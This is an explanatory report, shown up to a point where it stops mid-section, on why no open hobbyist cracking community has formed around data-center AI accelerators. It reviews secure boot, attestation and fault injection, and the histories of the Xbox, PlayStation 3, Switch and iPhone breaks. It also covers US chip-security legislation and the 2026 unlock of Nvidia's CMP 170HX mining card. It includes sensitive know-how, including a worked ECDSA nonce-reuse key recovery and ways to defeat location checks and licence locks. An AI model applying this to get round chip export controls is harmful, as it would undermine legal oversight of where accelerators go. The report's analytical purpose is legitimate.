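# The absence of open hobbyist cracking communities around data-center AI accelerators

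## What are hobbyist cracking communities and data-center AI accelerators?

A hobbyist cracking community is a loose group of people outside a manufacturer who break the restrictions on a device, mostly without pay, and share their tools and findings in public. A data-center AI accelerator is a processor that companies sell or rent for large-scale AI work, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 or Google's TPU. Hobbyist communities have broken the restrictions on many game consoles and phones, but no comparable community has formed around accelerators, which do most of the computing behind large AI models. This absence matters because the United States Congress is close to requiring some means of detecting whether exported accelerators end up in China. Several proposals would build the detection mechanism into the chip, where the chip's owner would have physical access to it and might want to break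 it.

### Who belongs to the community

Many people outside these communities also crack devices or profit from cracked ones. Someone who downloads a finished tool to play copied games uses the community's work without adding to its knowledge. A shop that sells modified consoles or unlocked phones may employ very skilled people, but it makes its money from its methods and so has good reason to keep them secret.

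University researchers publish their work, often in more detail than hobbyists do, but they are paid for it and choose targets partly for novelty. They also usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately to the manufacturer and publish after allowing time for a fix. They typically produce a paper and a demonstration, while hobbyists tend to aim for a tool that strangers can run at home. State attackers have more money and better equipment than either group, and they avoid publishing when they can.

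Hobbyist and professional cracking overlap. Some hobbyists work in computer security, and some shops sell devices that they unlocked with free tools. This report focuses on hobbyist communities because they publish their results, which manufacturers, regulators and smugglers can all read. The absence around accelerators is therefore an absence of public work. Nobody can count the breaks that a repair shop or an intelligence agency keeps secret.

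### The accelerator as an object

An H100 is a chip roughly the size of a postage stamp, with stacks of fast memory beside it in the same sealed package. The package sits on a circuit board along with voltage regulators, connectors and a small flash memory chip. Some boards slot into an ordinary server like a graphics card. Others are modules that server makers mount eight to a baseboard. Nvidia's largest systems fill a liquid-cooled rack, with dozens of accelerators sharing power and high-speed links.

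This layout makes an H100 harder to probe than an ordinary PC. The wires between its processor and memory run inside the package, while a PC's run across the circuit board, where a patient person can attach a probe.

The flash chip holds firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and manages its clocks, temperature, power and memory. Manufacturers also use firmware, along with tiny fuses blown at the factory, to disable capabilities that the silicon physically has. These feature locks let them sell one chip design as several products at different prices.

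Accelerators mostly belong to large cloud companies, AI developers, governments, universities and "neoclouds", firms whose main business is renting out accelerators. An individual who uses one has usually rented it by the hour. The renter connects to it remotely and can run a model on it, but has no physical access to the board to do things like solder a wire to it.

### From power-on to running software

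When a technician switches on a server with one accelerator in it, the accelerator starts up in stages. Makers differ in how many stages they use and which small processor handles each one, but most modern locked devices follow the same general pattern.

When the chip powers on, a small control processor inside it starts first. The first code it runs is the boot ROM, which the factory fixed in the silicon. Neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can change that code, so any mistake in it is permanent.

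In a process called secure boot, the boot ROM copies the first block of firmware from the flash chip and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the block changes. It then uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the manufacturer signed a block with that fingerprint. If the signature is valid, the block runs and checks the next one the same way, and so on up the chain. Start-up halts if any signature is invalid. A careful design also compares the firmware's version number with a counter in the fuses, because otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old, signed release that has a known vulnerability.

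The later stages initialize the memory, set the clocks and apply any feature locks. The server's operating system then finds the accelerator and loads a driver for it, and the driver may load further signed firmware. A user's program can send work to the chip only after these steps.

Recent accelerators offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Before sending a valuable model into it, a customer who does not trust the operator requests attestation, a signed report of what the chip is and what firmware it runs. The chip builds the report from hashes recorded during start-up and signs it with a private key that, in theory, never leaves the chip. The customer then compares the hashes with those the manufacturer vouches for. This check depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can use any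 machine to sign a false report that lists approved firmware.

An attacker can target any link in this chain. The code that reads a firmware block may contain a programming error that lets a malformed block take control before the signature check finishes. If there is no such error, an attacker with physical access to the chip can try fault injection, which means physically disturbing the chip to cause an error they can exploit. In the textbook case, the attacker wires into the power supply and drops the voltage for a fraction of a second, just as the processor decides whether the signature is valid. If this works, the processor skips the instruction that would have halted it and runs unsigned firmware. Because the attacker doesn't know the right instant in advance, they automate the process and reset the device thousands of times with slightly different timing, destroying some chips in the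 process.

A fault attack of this sort opens only the unit being attacked. A class break is more valuable to an attacker because it is a flaw that, once found, defeats every unit of a model. A fault attack can lead to a class break, since an attacker who opens one unit can often read out hidden code and may find a software error in it that works on all the others. If the error is in the boot ROM, the manufacturer can fix it only in chips it has not made yet.

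### Why put a lock on an exported chip

The argument for on-chip locks starts from the fact that paper-based export controls work badly. *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building enforcement into the hardware. A CNAS follow-up that December, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, while investigators may need years to expose it. After export, neither the seller nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds the chips.

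The proposed remedy is hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware that verify or limit how the chip is used. The December paper gives three examples.

- **Location verification.** The chip answers periodic signals, or pings, from servers in known places, and the delay sets a ceiling on its distance. No signal outruns light, so a reply after time $t$ means a distance of at most $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server.
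- **Bandwidth limits.** Fast links work only among a set number of chips, so that exported units cannot join into a cluster big enough to train the most advanced models.
- **Offline licensing.** The chip consumes a licence as it computes, and slows down or stops when the licensed amount of work runs out.

All three depend on the start-up sequence. The owner of a smuggled chip can delay a ping, which only makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed one up. To make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Singapore, the owner needs a machine near Singapore that can answer in the chip's name, which requires the chip's private key. To defeat a licence, the owner has to get past secure boot and run firmware that miscounts or stops counting.

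In its January report, CNAS found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had much of the required functionality, but that commercial versions typically do not have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. They would need hardening before anyone relied on them for export control, which CNAS estimated would take leading firms 18 months to four years. It distinguished between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Indelible traces of tampering may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but the chip itself has to resist tampering where they cannot. CNAS also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current chips, implicitly acknowledging that people outside the manufacturer should examine them.

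In CNAS's proposed design, a security module blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date, which forces owners to install fixes. This is a sensible way to handle firmware flaws that the manufacturer knows about, but it doesn't help with flaws that only an attacker knows about or with flaws in the boot ROM.

A governed accelerator here means one with a mechanism that its owner may want to defeat. Securing it is more like securing a games console than an ordinary server, because the person to keep out is the owner, who can open the machine and work directly on the hardware.

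### American law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute in force requires accelerators to carry such a mechanism, though one is close. Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

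By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). After a Senate hearing on 3 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed had agreed to include it in the final package. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

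The act would require less than the phrase "on-chip governance" suggests. An amendment text of 28 June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports that allows reliable verification of whether a product has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The Senate bill as introduced (GovInfo) allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or physical. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options in the act as drafted as facility inspections, company attestations (statements by a firm, unrelated to the cryptographic report described above) and location pings. If the final text keeps that range, some exporters might comply through inspections and attestations, without adding any new lock to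 their chips for anyone to crack.

Industry accounts differ on whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Neither account covers how long a tracking function would survive an owner determined to remove it.

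Other recent measures do not change the chips themselves. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in third countries, effective 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the rule's main changes, which all concern licensing and classification rather than on-chip mechanisms.

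On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool is an open-source program that runs on the server and sends accelerator data to Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). It adds cryptographic attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, but that figure doesn't measure how well it resists smugglers. Whoever controls a server can stop the program. Nvidia would presumably notice that the data had stopped, but would then have to send someone to inspect the site.

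### Two claims to test

The worry about missing hobbyists rests on two claims, and one can be true without the other.

According to the price explanation, no community exists because accelerators are too expensive and too hard to get for amateurs to buy them, open them and occasionally destroy one. If so, a supply of cheap units should produce a community. The obvious rival explanation is that amateurs lack a motive. People break locks that keep them from something they want, and an H100 already runs almost any program its owner writes for it.

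The claim about security is that accelerators are weaker without a hobbyist community, because flaws that hobbyists would have published remain available to anyone who finds them and keeps them secret. How much weaker depends on who else is looking and on the rediscovery rate, the yearly chance that someone else independently finds a flaw that one party is keeping secret. If that rate is low, a government or a smuggling ring could use the same flaw for years. But publishing a flaw also does harm when it is in the boot ROM of a governed accelerator, because the manufacturer cannot repair the units already abroad and any owner who wants to remove the lock can read how.

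## How did public communities break consoles and phones?

Breaking a locked device and releasing the result for others to use takes several skills, and hardly anyone has all of them. So the console and phone communities split the work among people who mostly never met, each building on what someone else had published. Most of the famous breaks roughly follow the sequence below, though some breaks skipped steps or took them out of order.

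### The division of labour

Cracking starts with many cheap, identical units, which console makers supply. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), an academic review of attacks on circuit boards, explains that these companies sell hardware below cost and earn the money back through royalties on games. A hobbyist can therefore afford to ruin one or two consoles. Millions of other people own the same machine and may want whatever the hobbyist finds.

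Next, someone has to extract the firmware, because nobody can search for mistakes in code they can't read. This takes soldering skill, home-made instruments and sometimes access to a university laboratory. Very few people can do it, but the community needs only one of them, because every unit of a model usually runs the same code.

Documentation takes a lot of time but almost no equipment. Volunteers draw connector diagrams, label circuit board parts and write notes on what each piece of firmware does. Many of them will never find a flaw, but their notes let good programmers with no soldering experience join in.

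Such a programmer often finds the first usable flaw. On Nintendo's Wii (2006), the flaw was in how The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess loaded saved games. The game lets players name the hero's horse, but it didn't check the length of the name when it loaded a save. Prado's *Breaking the console*, a history of console security, describes how a save file with an overlong name let owners run their own programs.

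The first demonstration of an exploit usually works only some of the time, on one software version, when its author runs it. Turning it into a reliable tool takes ordinary engineering, such as supporting every board revision, writing an installer, and making sure a failed attempt doesn't ruin the machine. On the Wii, this work produced the Homebrew Channel, a menu from which owners could start unofficial programs the same way they started official ones.

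People with no expertise then install the tool, and this is when people usually start making money from it. The first PlayStation (1994) checked each disc for a signal that ordinary CD writers couldn't reproduce. A modchip, a small microcontroller soldered to the board, imitated the signal. Dozens of designs appeared within a year of the launch, according to Prado, and many needed only a few soldered wires. Shops and market stalls did the soldering, mostly for customers who wanted copied games.

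The manufacturer then responds with a software update, a revised circuit board or a ban from its online service, and the community starts again with better notes. On the Xbox 360, hobbyists found a way to start an old, flawed version of the system software, and Microsoft issued an update that blocked downgrades. In 2011 two hobbyists known as GliGli and Tiros developed a fault injection attack that used cheap parts. Microsoft could stop this attack only by changing the hardware.

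### The first Xbox, 2002

Microsoft launched the original Xbox in November 2001 with parts similar to those in an ordinary PC. Its security relied on 512 bytes of start-up code hidden inside one of the chips. This code held the key for decrypting the next stage of start-up. The flash chip contained a decoy start-up program with the wrong keys and decryption method.

Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, was confused for a while by the decoy. Then he overwrote the place in the flash chip where the processor should have started executing code, and the console still started normally, so the real code had to be somewhere else.

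Huang's May 2002 memo, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, lists the ways he considered of reaching the hidden code and what each would have cost. Opening the chip required an electron microscope, and probing the main memory required four adapters at about $600 each. A link between two chips looked easier because it had only ten signals and ran in straight lines across the board, but a commercial analyser for that type of link cost upward of $25,000. He made his own tap instead, from a $33 circuit board and a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. He noted that a suitable replacement for the chip would cost about $50. The hidden code crossed the link unencrypted, and he recorded it with the tap.

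According to Harrison and colleagues, Microsoft left that link open because its engineers assumed that it was too fast for amateur equipment and that nobody with professional equipment would care to look. A processor that could hold the start-up code would also have cost more.

Every console held the same key, so Huang had produced a class break from a single machine; as The Register put it in *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key*, "if you've got one, you've got them all". He published his work, apparently after some discussion with Microsoft and with lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The law stopped him from sharing the key, according to Linux Today's *Taking on Microsoft and the DMCA*, so he described how to get it. According to the same item, he did it because he thought it "might be fun" to poke around. Under his nickname, bunnie,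 he also posted connector diagrams, photographs of the bare chips and lists of memory locations in *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*.

Other people found the next flaws by reading the code he had shown them how to extract. To check that nobody had altered the next stage, the start-up code looked for a fixed value at the end of it. This would have worked with the cipher Microsoft first planned to use, in which any change garbles everything after it. But Microsoft switched ciphers late in development, and with the new one an attacker could change almost anything and leave the final value intact.

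Microsoft replaced the key and added an integrity check that looked sound. The hardware hadn't changed, so people extracted the new key the same way as the old one. The new check relied on an algorithm with a known weakness, in which certain pairs of changes cancel out. Hobbyists used this weakness to redirect the console to their own code.

Some hackers refused to use Microsoft's key because they feared the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against circumventing copy protection. They looked for flaws that didn't require it and found several. One was the kind of mistake that a large group of curious people with free time is good at finding. Microsoft's engineers had assumed that the processor would halt when it ran past its highest memory address. Someone tested this and found that it continued from address zero, where an attacker could have code waiting.

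Installation got easier too. Early modchips needed a lot of soldering, but some later ones pressed against contacts the factory had used for programming. Flaws in how games such as MechAssault handled saves eventually removed the need for any chip.

The people doing this work wanted different things. Michael Steil of the Xbox Linux Project, which put the free operating system Linux on the console, thought Microsoft had brought them together by designing one security system to block Linux, unlicensed software and copied games (*17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, 2005). People who wanted a cheap Linux computer therefore had to defeat the same system as people who wanted free games, and both groups could use the work that Linux enthusiasts published.

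### The PlayStation 3, 2010

Sony, by contrast, let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux through an official menu from the console's launch in 2006. Research groups bought the console as a cheap source of computing power, and the US Department of Defense built a cluster from 1,760 of them, as a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News recalled.

Sony then dropped Linux support from the slimmer PlayStation 3 it released in 2009. In January 2010 George Hotz, already known for unlocking the first iPhone, announced that he had used Linux to gain access to the console's most privileged software. On 1 April Sony, citing security, released an update that removed Linux support from consoles people already owned. Owners who refused the update lost online play.

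That December, the hacking group fail0verflow showed at a conference in Berlin that Sony had made a serious mistake in its digital signatures. The group argued that the console had gone unbroken for four years largely because people who wanted to run Linux on it already could. The timing is consistent with that explanation, although Hotz's work earlier that year had also given other hackers a better starting point.

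Sony signed its software with a standard method called ECDSA. The signer holds a fixed private key $d$ and picks a fresh secret number $k$ for each signature. The signature is two numbers, $r$ and $s$. The signer computes $r$ from $k$ alone, and $s$ from $k$, $d$, $r$ and the hash $z$ of the software. All the arithmetic is modulo a large public number $n$, so only remainders after division by $n$ count.

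Sony used the same $k$ every time. Two signed programs then share the same $r$ and give an observer two equations:

$$s_1 k = z_1 + r d \pmod n$$

$$s_2 k = z_2 + r d \pmod n$$

Anyone can read $r$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ from the signatures and compute $z_1$ and $z_2$ from the software. That leaves two equations with two unknowns, $k$ and $d$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $d$ and gives $k = (z_1 - z_2)/(s_1 - s_2)$. Putting $k$ back into the first equation gives the private key, $d = (s_1 k - z_1)/r$.

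A toy example with $n = 17$ and $r = 7$ shows how little work this takes. Suppose the two hashes are 4 and 9, and the corresponding values of $s$ are 13 and 9. Then $k = (4 - 9)/(13 - 9) = -5/4$. Modulo 17, $-5$ is the same as 12, so $k = 12/4 = 3$. The key is $d = (13 \times 3 - 4)/7 = 5$. Real keys are dozens of digits long, but a laptop still does the calculation instantly. If each signature used a fresh $k$, every new equation would add a new unknown, and the observer would never have enough equations to find the key.

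Hotz published a Sony private key soon afterwards, which let people sign their own programs so that the console accepted them as Sony's. Sony sued him in January 2011 and settled within months. Fixing the consoles was harder, because those already in people's homes trusted that key and Sony could not easily revoke it, as Prado notes. Later updates moved new software to new keys, but consoles that owners chose not to update still accepted programs signed with the old one.

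### Nvidia's Tegra X1, 2018

The Nintendo Switch went on sale in 2017 with a Tegra X1, a small processor for mobile devices from Nvidia, now the leading maker of accelerators. In April 2018 Kate Temkin and a hobbyist group called ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. The chip has a recovery mode that accepts instructions over USB, and the code that handled them failed to check the length of a message properly. An attacker could send an overlong message and take control before the chip had verified any signature. Prado lists the equipment as a piece of wire and a USB connection to a PC.

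Temkin had reported the flaw to Nvidia and planned to wait until June to publish it, but someone leaked it anonymously. fail0verflow had found the same flaw independently and released its own exploit, which started Linux on the Switch. Meanwhile, Team Xecuter, a commercial group, was advertising a device for people who wanted copied games. Within about a year of the launch, several groups had found the same mistake in a chip that Nvidia's engineers had presumably reviewed. So many people examine a popular console that an easily reached flaw is unlikely to stay secret for long.

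Nvidia and Nintendo couldn't fix the flaw in the millions of consoles already sold and corrected it only in later hardware. Nintendo and American prosecutors took legal action against sellers of hacking devices. In 2022 an American court sentenced Gary Bowser, a member of Team Xecuter, to 40 months in prison.

The flaw also affected Nvidia's Shield television box, Google's Pixel C tablet and boards that Nvidia sold to robotics developers, all of which used the Tegra X1. Few hobbyists would have bothered to attack these products for their own sake. Their owners learned about the problem because Nintendo had put the same chip in a games console. Hobbyists have also worked on Nvidia's consumer graphics and mining cards, and any similar benefit for accelerators depends on how much they have in common with those cards.

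### checkm8 and the iPhone, 2019

iPhone owners had been breaking Apple's restrictions since 2007, a practice called jailbreaking. They wanted to install programs that Apple hadn't approved, change the look of the system or use another phone network. Most jailbreaks relied on errors in the operating system, which Apple could correct within weeks.

On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple could not patch any of these hundreds of millions of phones, because the boot ROM is permanently written into the chip. axi0mX said he found the flaw by studying a fix Apple had made to related code in a 2018 iOS beta. The fix protected only one copy of the code, and by studying it he found the vulnerable copy in the boot ROM. He thought other researchers had probably noticed the same thing and kept quiet.

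He released the attack for free, for others to build on. Within two months, a team had turned it into checkra1n, a jailbreak that ordinary owners could run. Companies that sell phone-searching equipment to police also built it into their products. Apple's phones from the 2018 models onward did not have the flaw.

The attack needed a cable, its effects didn't survive a restart, and it didn't reveal the owner's passcode. These limits made it more useful to a phone's owner than to a thief or a spy. They also made it worth less money, which may help explain why axi0mX gave it away.

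### What rising prices did to iPhone research

In August 2010 a student named Nicholas Allegra, known as comex, published a website that jailbroke an iPhone when its owner visited the page. The site took over the phone remotely through its browser, and Allegra charged nothing for it. Five years later Zerodium, a broker that bought security flaws and resold them to governments, offered $1 million for much the same capability against newer software. Zerodium raised its top iPhone price to $2 million in 2019, and by 2024 a rival, Crowdfense, was advertising $5 million to $7 million.

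Apple also began paying people to report flaws privately. Its bug bounty opened in 2016, by invitation only, with a top award of $200,000. In 2019 Apple let anyone take part and raised the maximum to $1 million. In October 2025 it set the top award at $2 million for a chain of flaws comparable to those in commercial spyware, and bonuses can bring the total above $5 million.

Someone who finds a serious iPhone flaw therefore has three choices. They can publish it and receive thanks and perhaps some donations. They can report it to Apple, which will pay them to keep it secret until it has released a fix. The flaw often becomes public after that, but too late to jailbreak an updated phone. Or they can sell it to a broker, which may pay more but requires that only its customers learn of the flaw for as long as it works. Publishing a flaw also destroys its value to everyone else who has been secretly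 using it, so a researcher with friends in the business may feel some pressure not to publish.

Public jailbreaks for new iPhones became rarer and took longer to appear as these prices rose, but higher prices were not the only reason. Apple made the phones much harder to break, which is part of why the prices went up, and added many of the features people had once jailbroken their phones to get. Also, the largest sums are for attacks that work remotely without any action by the victim, while a jailbreak can rely on a cooperative owner with a cable. Both usually need a flaw in the core of the operating system, so a hobbyist who publishes one is giving away something a buyer could have used to complete a far more expensive attack.

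Consoles went through a milder version of the same change. Sony opened a public bounty for the PlayStation in 2020, and researchers have since used it to report flaws in the PlayStation 5, including a chain of five that Prado describes. *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (Schneier, 2021) notes that fail0verflow claimed in November 2021 to have obtained the keys that decrypt the console's firmware. A reader commented on the article that neither the group nor Andy Nguyen, a Google security engineer with a separate break, had released details. In 2010, by contrast, fail0verflow had explained Sony's earlier mistake at a conference.

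### The Xbox One, 2013 to 2026

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and no one publicly broke its boot ROM for more than twelve years. Microsoft's engineers called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to TechSpot. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed a break at the RE//verse conference in 2026, and Schneier (2026) noted it in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* on 23 March.

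Hobbyists had already partly broken the console. In 2024 they published an attack on one of its operating systems, which let them copy games off the console. A Hacker News commenter who says they helped write the attack wouldn't call it a proper hack of the console, because it never reached the more privileged system underneath.

Gaasedelen used fault injection, which took a great deal of work. The boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily. The designers had also disabled the usual debugging connections and inserted random delays to make it hard to tell what the chip was doing at a given moment, so Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments to find out. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports campaigns of roughly 100,000 to millions of restarts. The attack needs two successful faults during a single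 start-up, and each works about 1% of the time, so a complete success comes about once in $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ attempts. If a restart took one second, the average wait would be nearly three hours, not counting the millions of trials needed to find the right settings.

The attack works only on the original 2013 model. Pure Xbox, a site for Xbox players, reports that it fails on the later One S and One X and needs several hardware modifications even on the original. Gaasedelen called it a "god mode hardware hack that cannot be patched", which is fair for those early consoles. Someone may yet turn it into a modchip, but the console is discontinued, so nobody stands to lose much money. Its main users may be people who want to preserve the console's software after Microsoft shuts down the online services.

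One reason it took so long is that Microsoft designed the console well. Tony Chen, an engineer on its security team, explained the design in a public talk in 2019. Harrison and colleagues cite him as saying that the team treated "every exposed pin" on the circuit board as a way in, but didn't worry about attacks on the inside of the chip, because those cost more than several video games. A commenter on Hacker News remembers the target as the price of ten games, about $600. That threshold is sensible for deterring someone who wants free games, but it would do little to deter a hobbyist who doesn't put a dollar value on his time, or an attacker who stands to gain much more than the price of ten games.

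The other explanation is that few people cared about breaking the Xbox One. Most of its games also ran on PCs, often better, so pirates and cheaters could use PCs instead. Microsoft also offered a developer mode in which owners could run their own software, including emulators of older consoles. Microsoft charged for this mode at first, asked for identification and limited the available memory, but it gave hobbyists much of what they wanted. One commenter recalled a Microsoft employee saying that the company had done this deliberately, to remove a reason for hobbyists and pirates to work together. If so, Microsoft had come to agree with Steil's diagnosis of the first Xbox.

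The comments are anonymous and don't prove why thousands of other people stayed away. Some participants also dismissed the weak-motive explanation as an after-the-fact excuse, arguing that hackers attack all sorts of things for the sake of it. Microsoft strengthened the console's security and weakened the motive to break it at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two explanations from this console alone.

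The PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month as the Xbox One, but it had more exclusive games and offered ordinary owners no developer mode. Hobbyists broke its system software repeatedly, which suggests that motive matters a good deal. Yet Prado finds no widely documented public break of its hardware root of trust, the fixed part of the chip on which secure boot depends. The hardware may have been well designed, or hobbyists may have had no need to attack it because they could repeatedly get in through the software.

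Nintendo's Switch 2, released in 2025, may give a cleaner answer. People have a strong motive to crack it because it has exclusive games and no official way for owners to run their own programs. It also has a newer Nvidia chip with better protection against fault injection. One Hacker News commenter predicts that it will still be uncracked in 2035. If that is right, lack of interest will be a poor explanation for that.

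## What hobbyist work on data-center accelerators exists?

Hobbyists have published almost nothing about the accelerators that AI companies buy today. By early December 2026, no copy of the hidden start-up code (boot ROM) of an H100, a Blackwell chip, Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium had surfaced on the forums and code-sharing sites where console hackers would post one. Nobody had announced a break of these boot ROMs, and no known public tool unlocked any of the chips.

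In 2026, hobbyists unlocked the chip used in the A100, an accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2020. They did this on a cheap mining card that contained the same chip with most of its useful features locked.

### Current chips

An accelerator's driver loads some of its firmware from ordinary files, so anyone who has the driver package has a copy. Linux developers have also documented Falcons, the small control processors inside Nvidia's chips. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three security levels for code running on a Falcon, and code at the highest level has access to nearly everything on the chip. But a hobbyist with these files and notes can't run their own code at that level, and the files don't include the boot ROM.

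Academic researchers have also had trouble studying the internals of these chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examined the trusted execution environment that Nvidia introduced with the H100. Its experiments were run through one piece of the driver, the only open-source part of the system. The paper offers reasoned guesses about some of the components that the experiments couldn't reach. If hobbyists had already posted the missing firmware, the researchers would presumably have used it.

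Someone may still have broken an H100 without it being publicly known. The people most interested in cheap accelerators trade advice on Discord servers, in Bilibili videos and on Chinese marketplaces, which are hard for outsiders to search. Some people also delay publishing finished work. In 2026 a researcher known as Kate found a serious flaw in the A100's silicon and reported it to Nvidia. She published it only after someone else had found it independently, so for a time at least two people outside Nvidia knew about the unpublished flaw.

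It is easier to be confident that no hobbyist community has formed around the current chips than that nobody has broken one, because people would notice a community. In early 2026, someone searching for a break of the A100's silicon would have found several years of notes but no break, and would have been wrong to conclude that the silicon was secure.

### The CMP 170HX

In 2021, people were buying large numbers of graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers had trouble finding any. Nvidia responded with a separate line of cards for miners. The best of them, the CMP 170HX, launched on 1 September 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Is Ready To Mine Mountains Of Ethereum* cites a reseller listing of $4,300, while Wilson's *NVIDIA’s CMP 170HX With An Onboard GA100 GPU* puts the price at about $5,000.

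The mining card used the same GA100 chip as the A100. HotHardware guessed that Nvidia was using up partly defective chips that had failed the A100's tests. The card would otherwise have been a cheap substitute for an accelerator, so Nvidia locked almost everything that miners didn't need.

The A100 came with 40 or 80 GB of memory, but the mining card made only 8 or 10 GB available, depending on the version, even though the rest was physically present in the package. This didn't bother miners, because the file that Ethereum mining needed was still under 5 GB.

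Nvidia also slowed the card's arithmetic. Nearly all scientific and AI software relies on an instruction called fused multiply-add, which computes $a \times b + c$ in one step. The card has 4,480 arithmetic units running at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second. Each unit can do one multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two operations, so the card's top speed should be

$$4{,}480 \times 2 \times 1.41 \text{ billion} \approx 12.6 \text{ trillion operations per second.}$$

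In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, the hobbyist niconiconi measured the card at 0.39 trillion floating-point operations per second in October 2023. That is almost exactly one thirty-second of its top speed, which suggests a deliberate limit, and it made the card slower at floating-point arithmetic than graphics cards from 15 years earlier. Nvidia left whole-number arithmetic, which mining uses, mostly unrestricted.

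Finally, Nvidia restricted the card's connections. An A100 exchanges data with the rest of the computer over 16 lanes of a standard link called PCI Express. The mining card used four lanes at the standard's slowest speed, and Nvidia enforced this partly by leaving capacitors off the circuit board. It also left off the parts for NVLink, the faster link that joins several accelerators.

### Hobbyists study the card

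Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, and mining farms that closed sold their cards. By the time of niconiconi's tests, a used CMP 170HX cost $400 to $500 in China. That was cheap enough for an individual to take one apart, and its memory was still about 1.5 times as fast as that of the best gaming cards.

niconiconi bought one to simulate electromagnetic fields in circuit boards. The resulting article has benchmarks, instructions for taking the card apart, a guide to water-cooling it and a repair log. The board turned out to be nearly identical to that of the 40 GB A100, with some components missing. It matched leaked A100 circuit diagrams so closely that niconiconi used them to repair a broken card. The article even suggests that A100 owners who plan a risky modification practise on the mining card first.

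Some owners worked within the locks. One of them, niconiconi, changed two lines in a fluid-simulation program so that it no longer used multiply-add instructions. Its speed rose from 2,276 million to 7,681 million cell updates per second, about 90% of what a real A100 achieves. The change worked because the program spends most of its time waiting for memory, which Nvidia hadn't slowed down. It was much less practical for ordinary software, since many standard libraries contain hand-written code full of multiply-adds. The workaround also didn't recover the hidden memory.

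niconiconi saw little chance of removing the locks themselves. Nvidia's recent cards check the signature on their firmware, and although someone had found a way around the check on an older generation, it didn't work on this one. The article called modified firmware "impossible for the foreseeable future".

Hackaday's *Hacking an NVIDIA CMP 170HX crypto GPU for EM sim work* (2024) brought the teardown to a wider audience of hobbyists. Volunteers collected benchmarks, board analysis, driver instructions and notes on firmware signing on a documentation site called 170th Street, and invited anyone to add to them. The site's stated goal was "to fully unlock the GA100 silicon inside". The console communities had gone through the same documentation stage.

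The card also shared a component with the Nintendo Switch. In *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret*, vbe0201 points out that Nvidia's graphics chips and the Switch both contain Falcon processors. Console hackers therefore had their own reason to study the Falcon, apart from the Tegra X1 flaw that had already opened the Switch.

### The software unlock, mid-2026

The first break came from Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, who in June 2026 published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, a paper about a flaw in code that Nvidia had signed for the Falcon. The fullest press account, King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), describes a software-only method that requires neither Nvidia's signing key nor opening the card.

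Nvidia had recorded the card's limits in fuses, which nobody can restore once they are blown. But firmware had to read the fuses and enforce the limits, and the flaw let an owner override the firmware's decision without changing the fuses. According to King of Computer Media, the override also survives reinstalling the driver.

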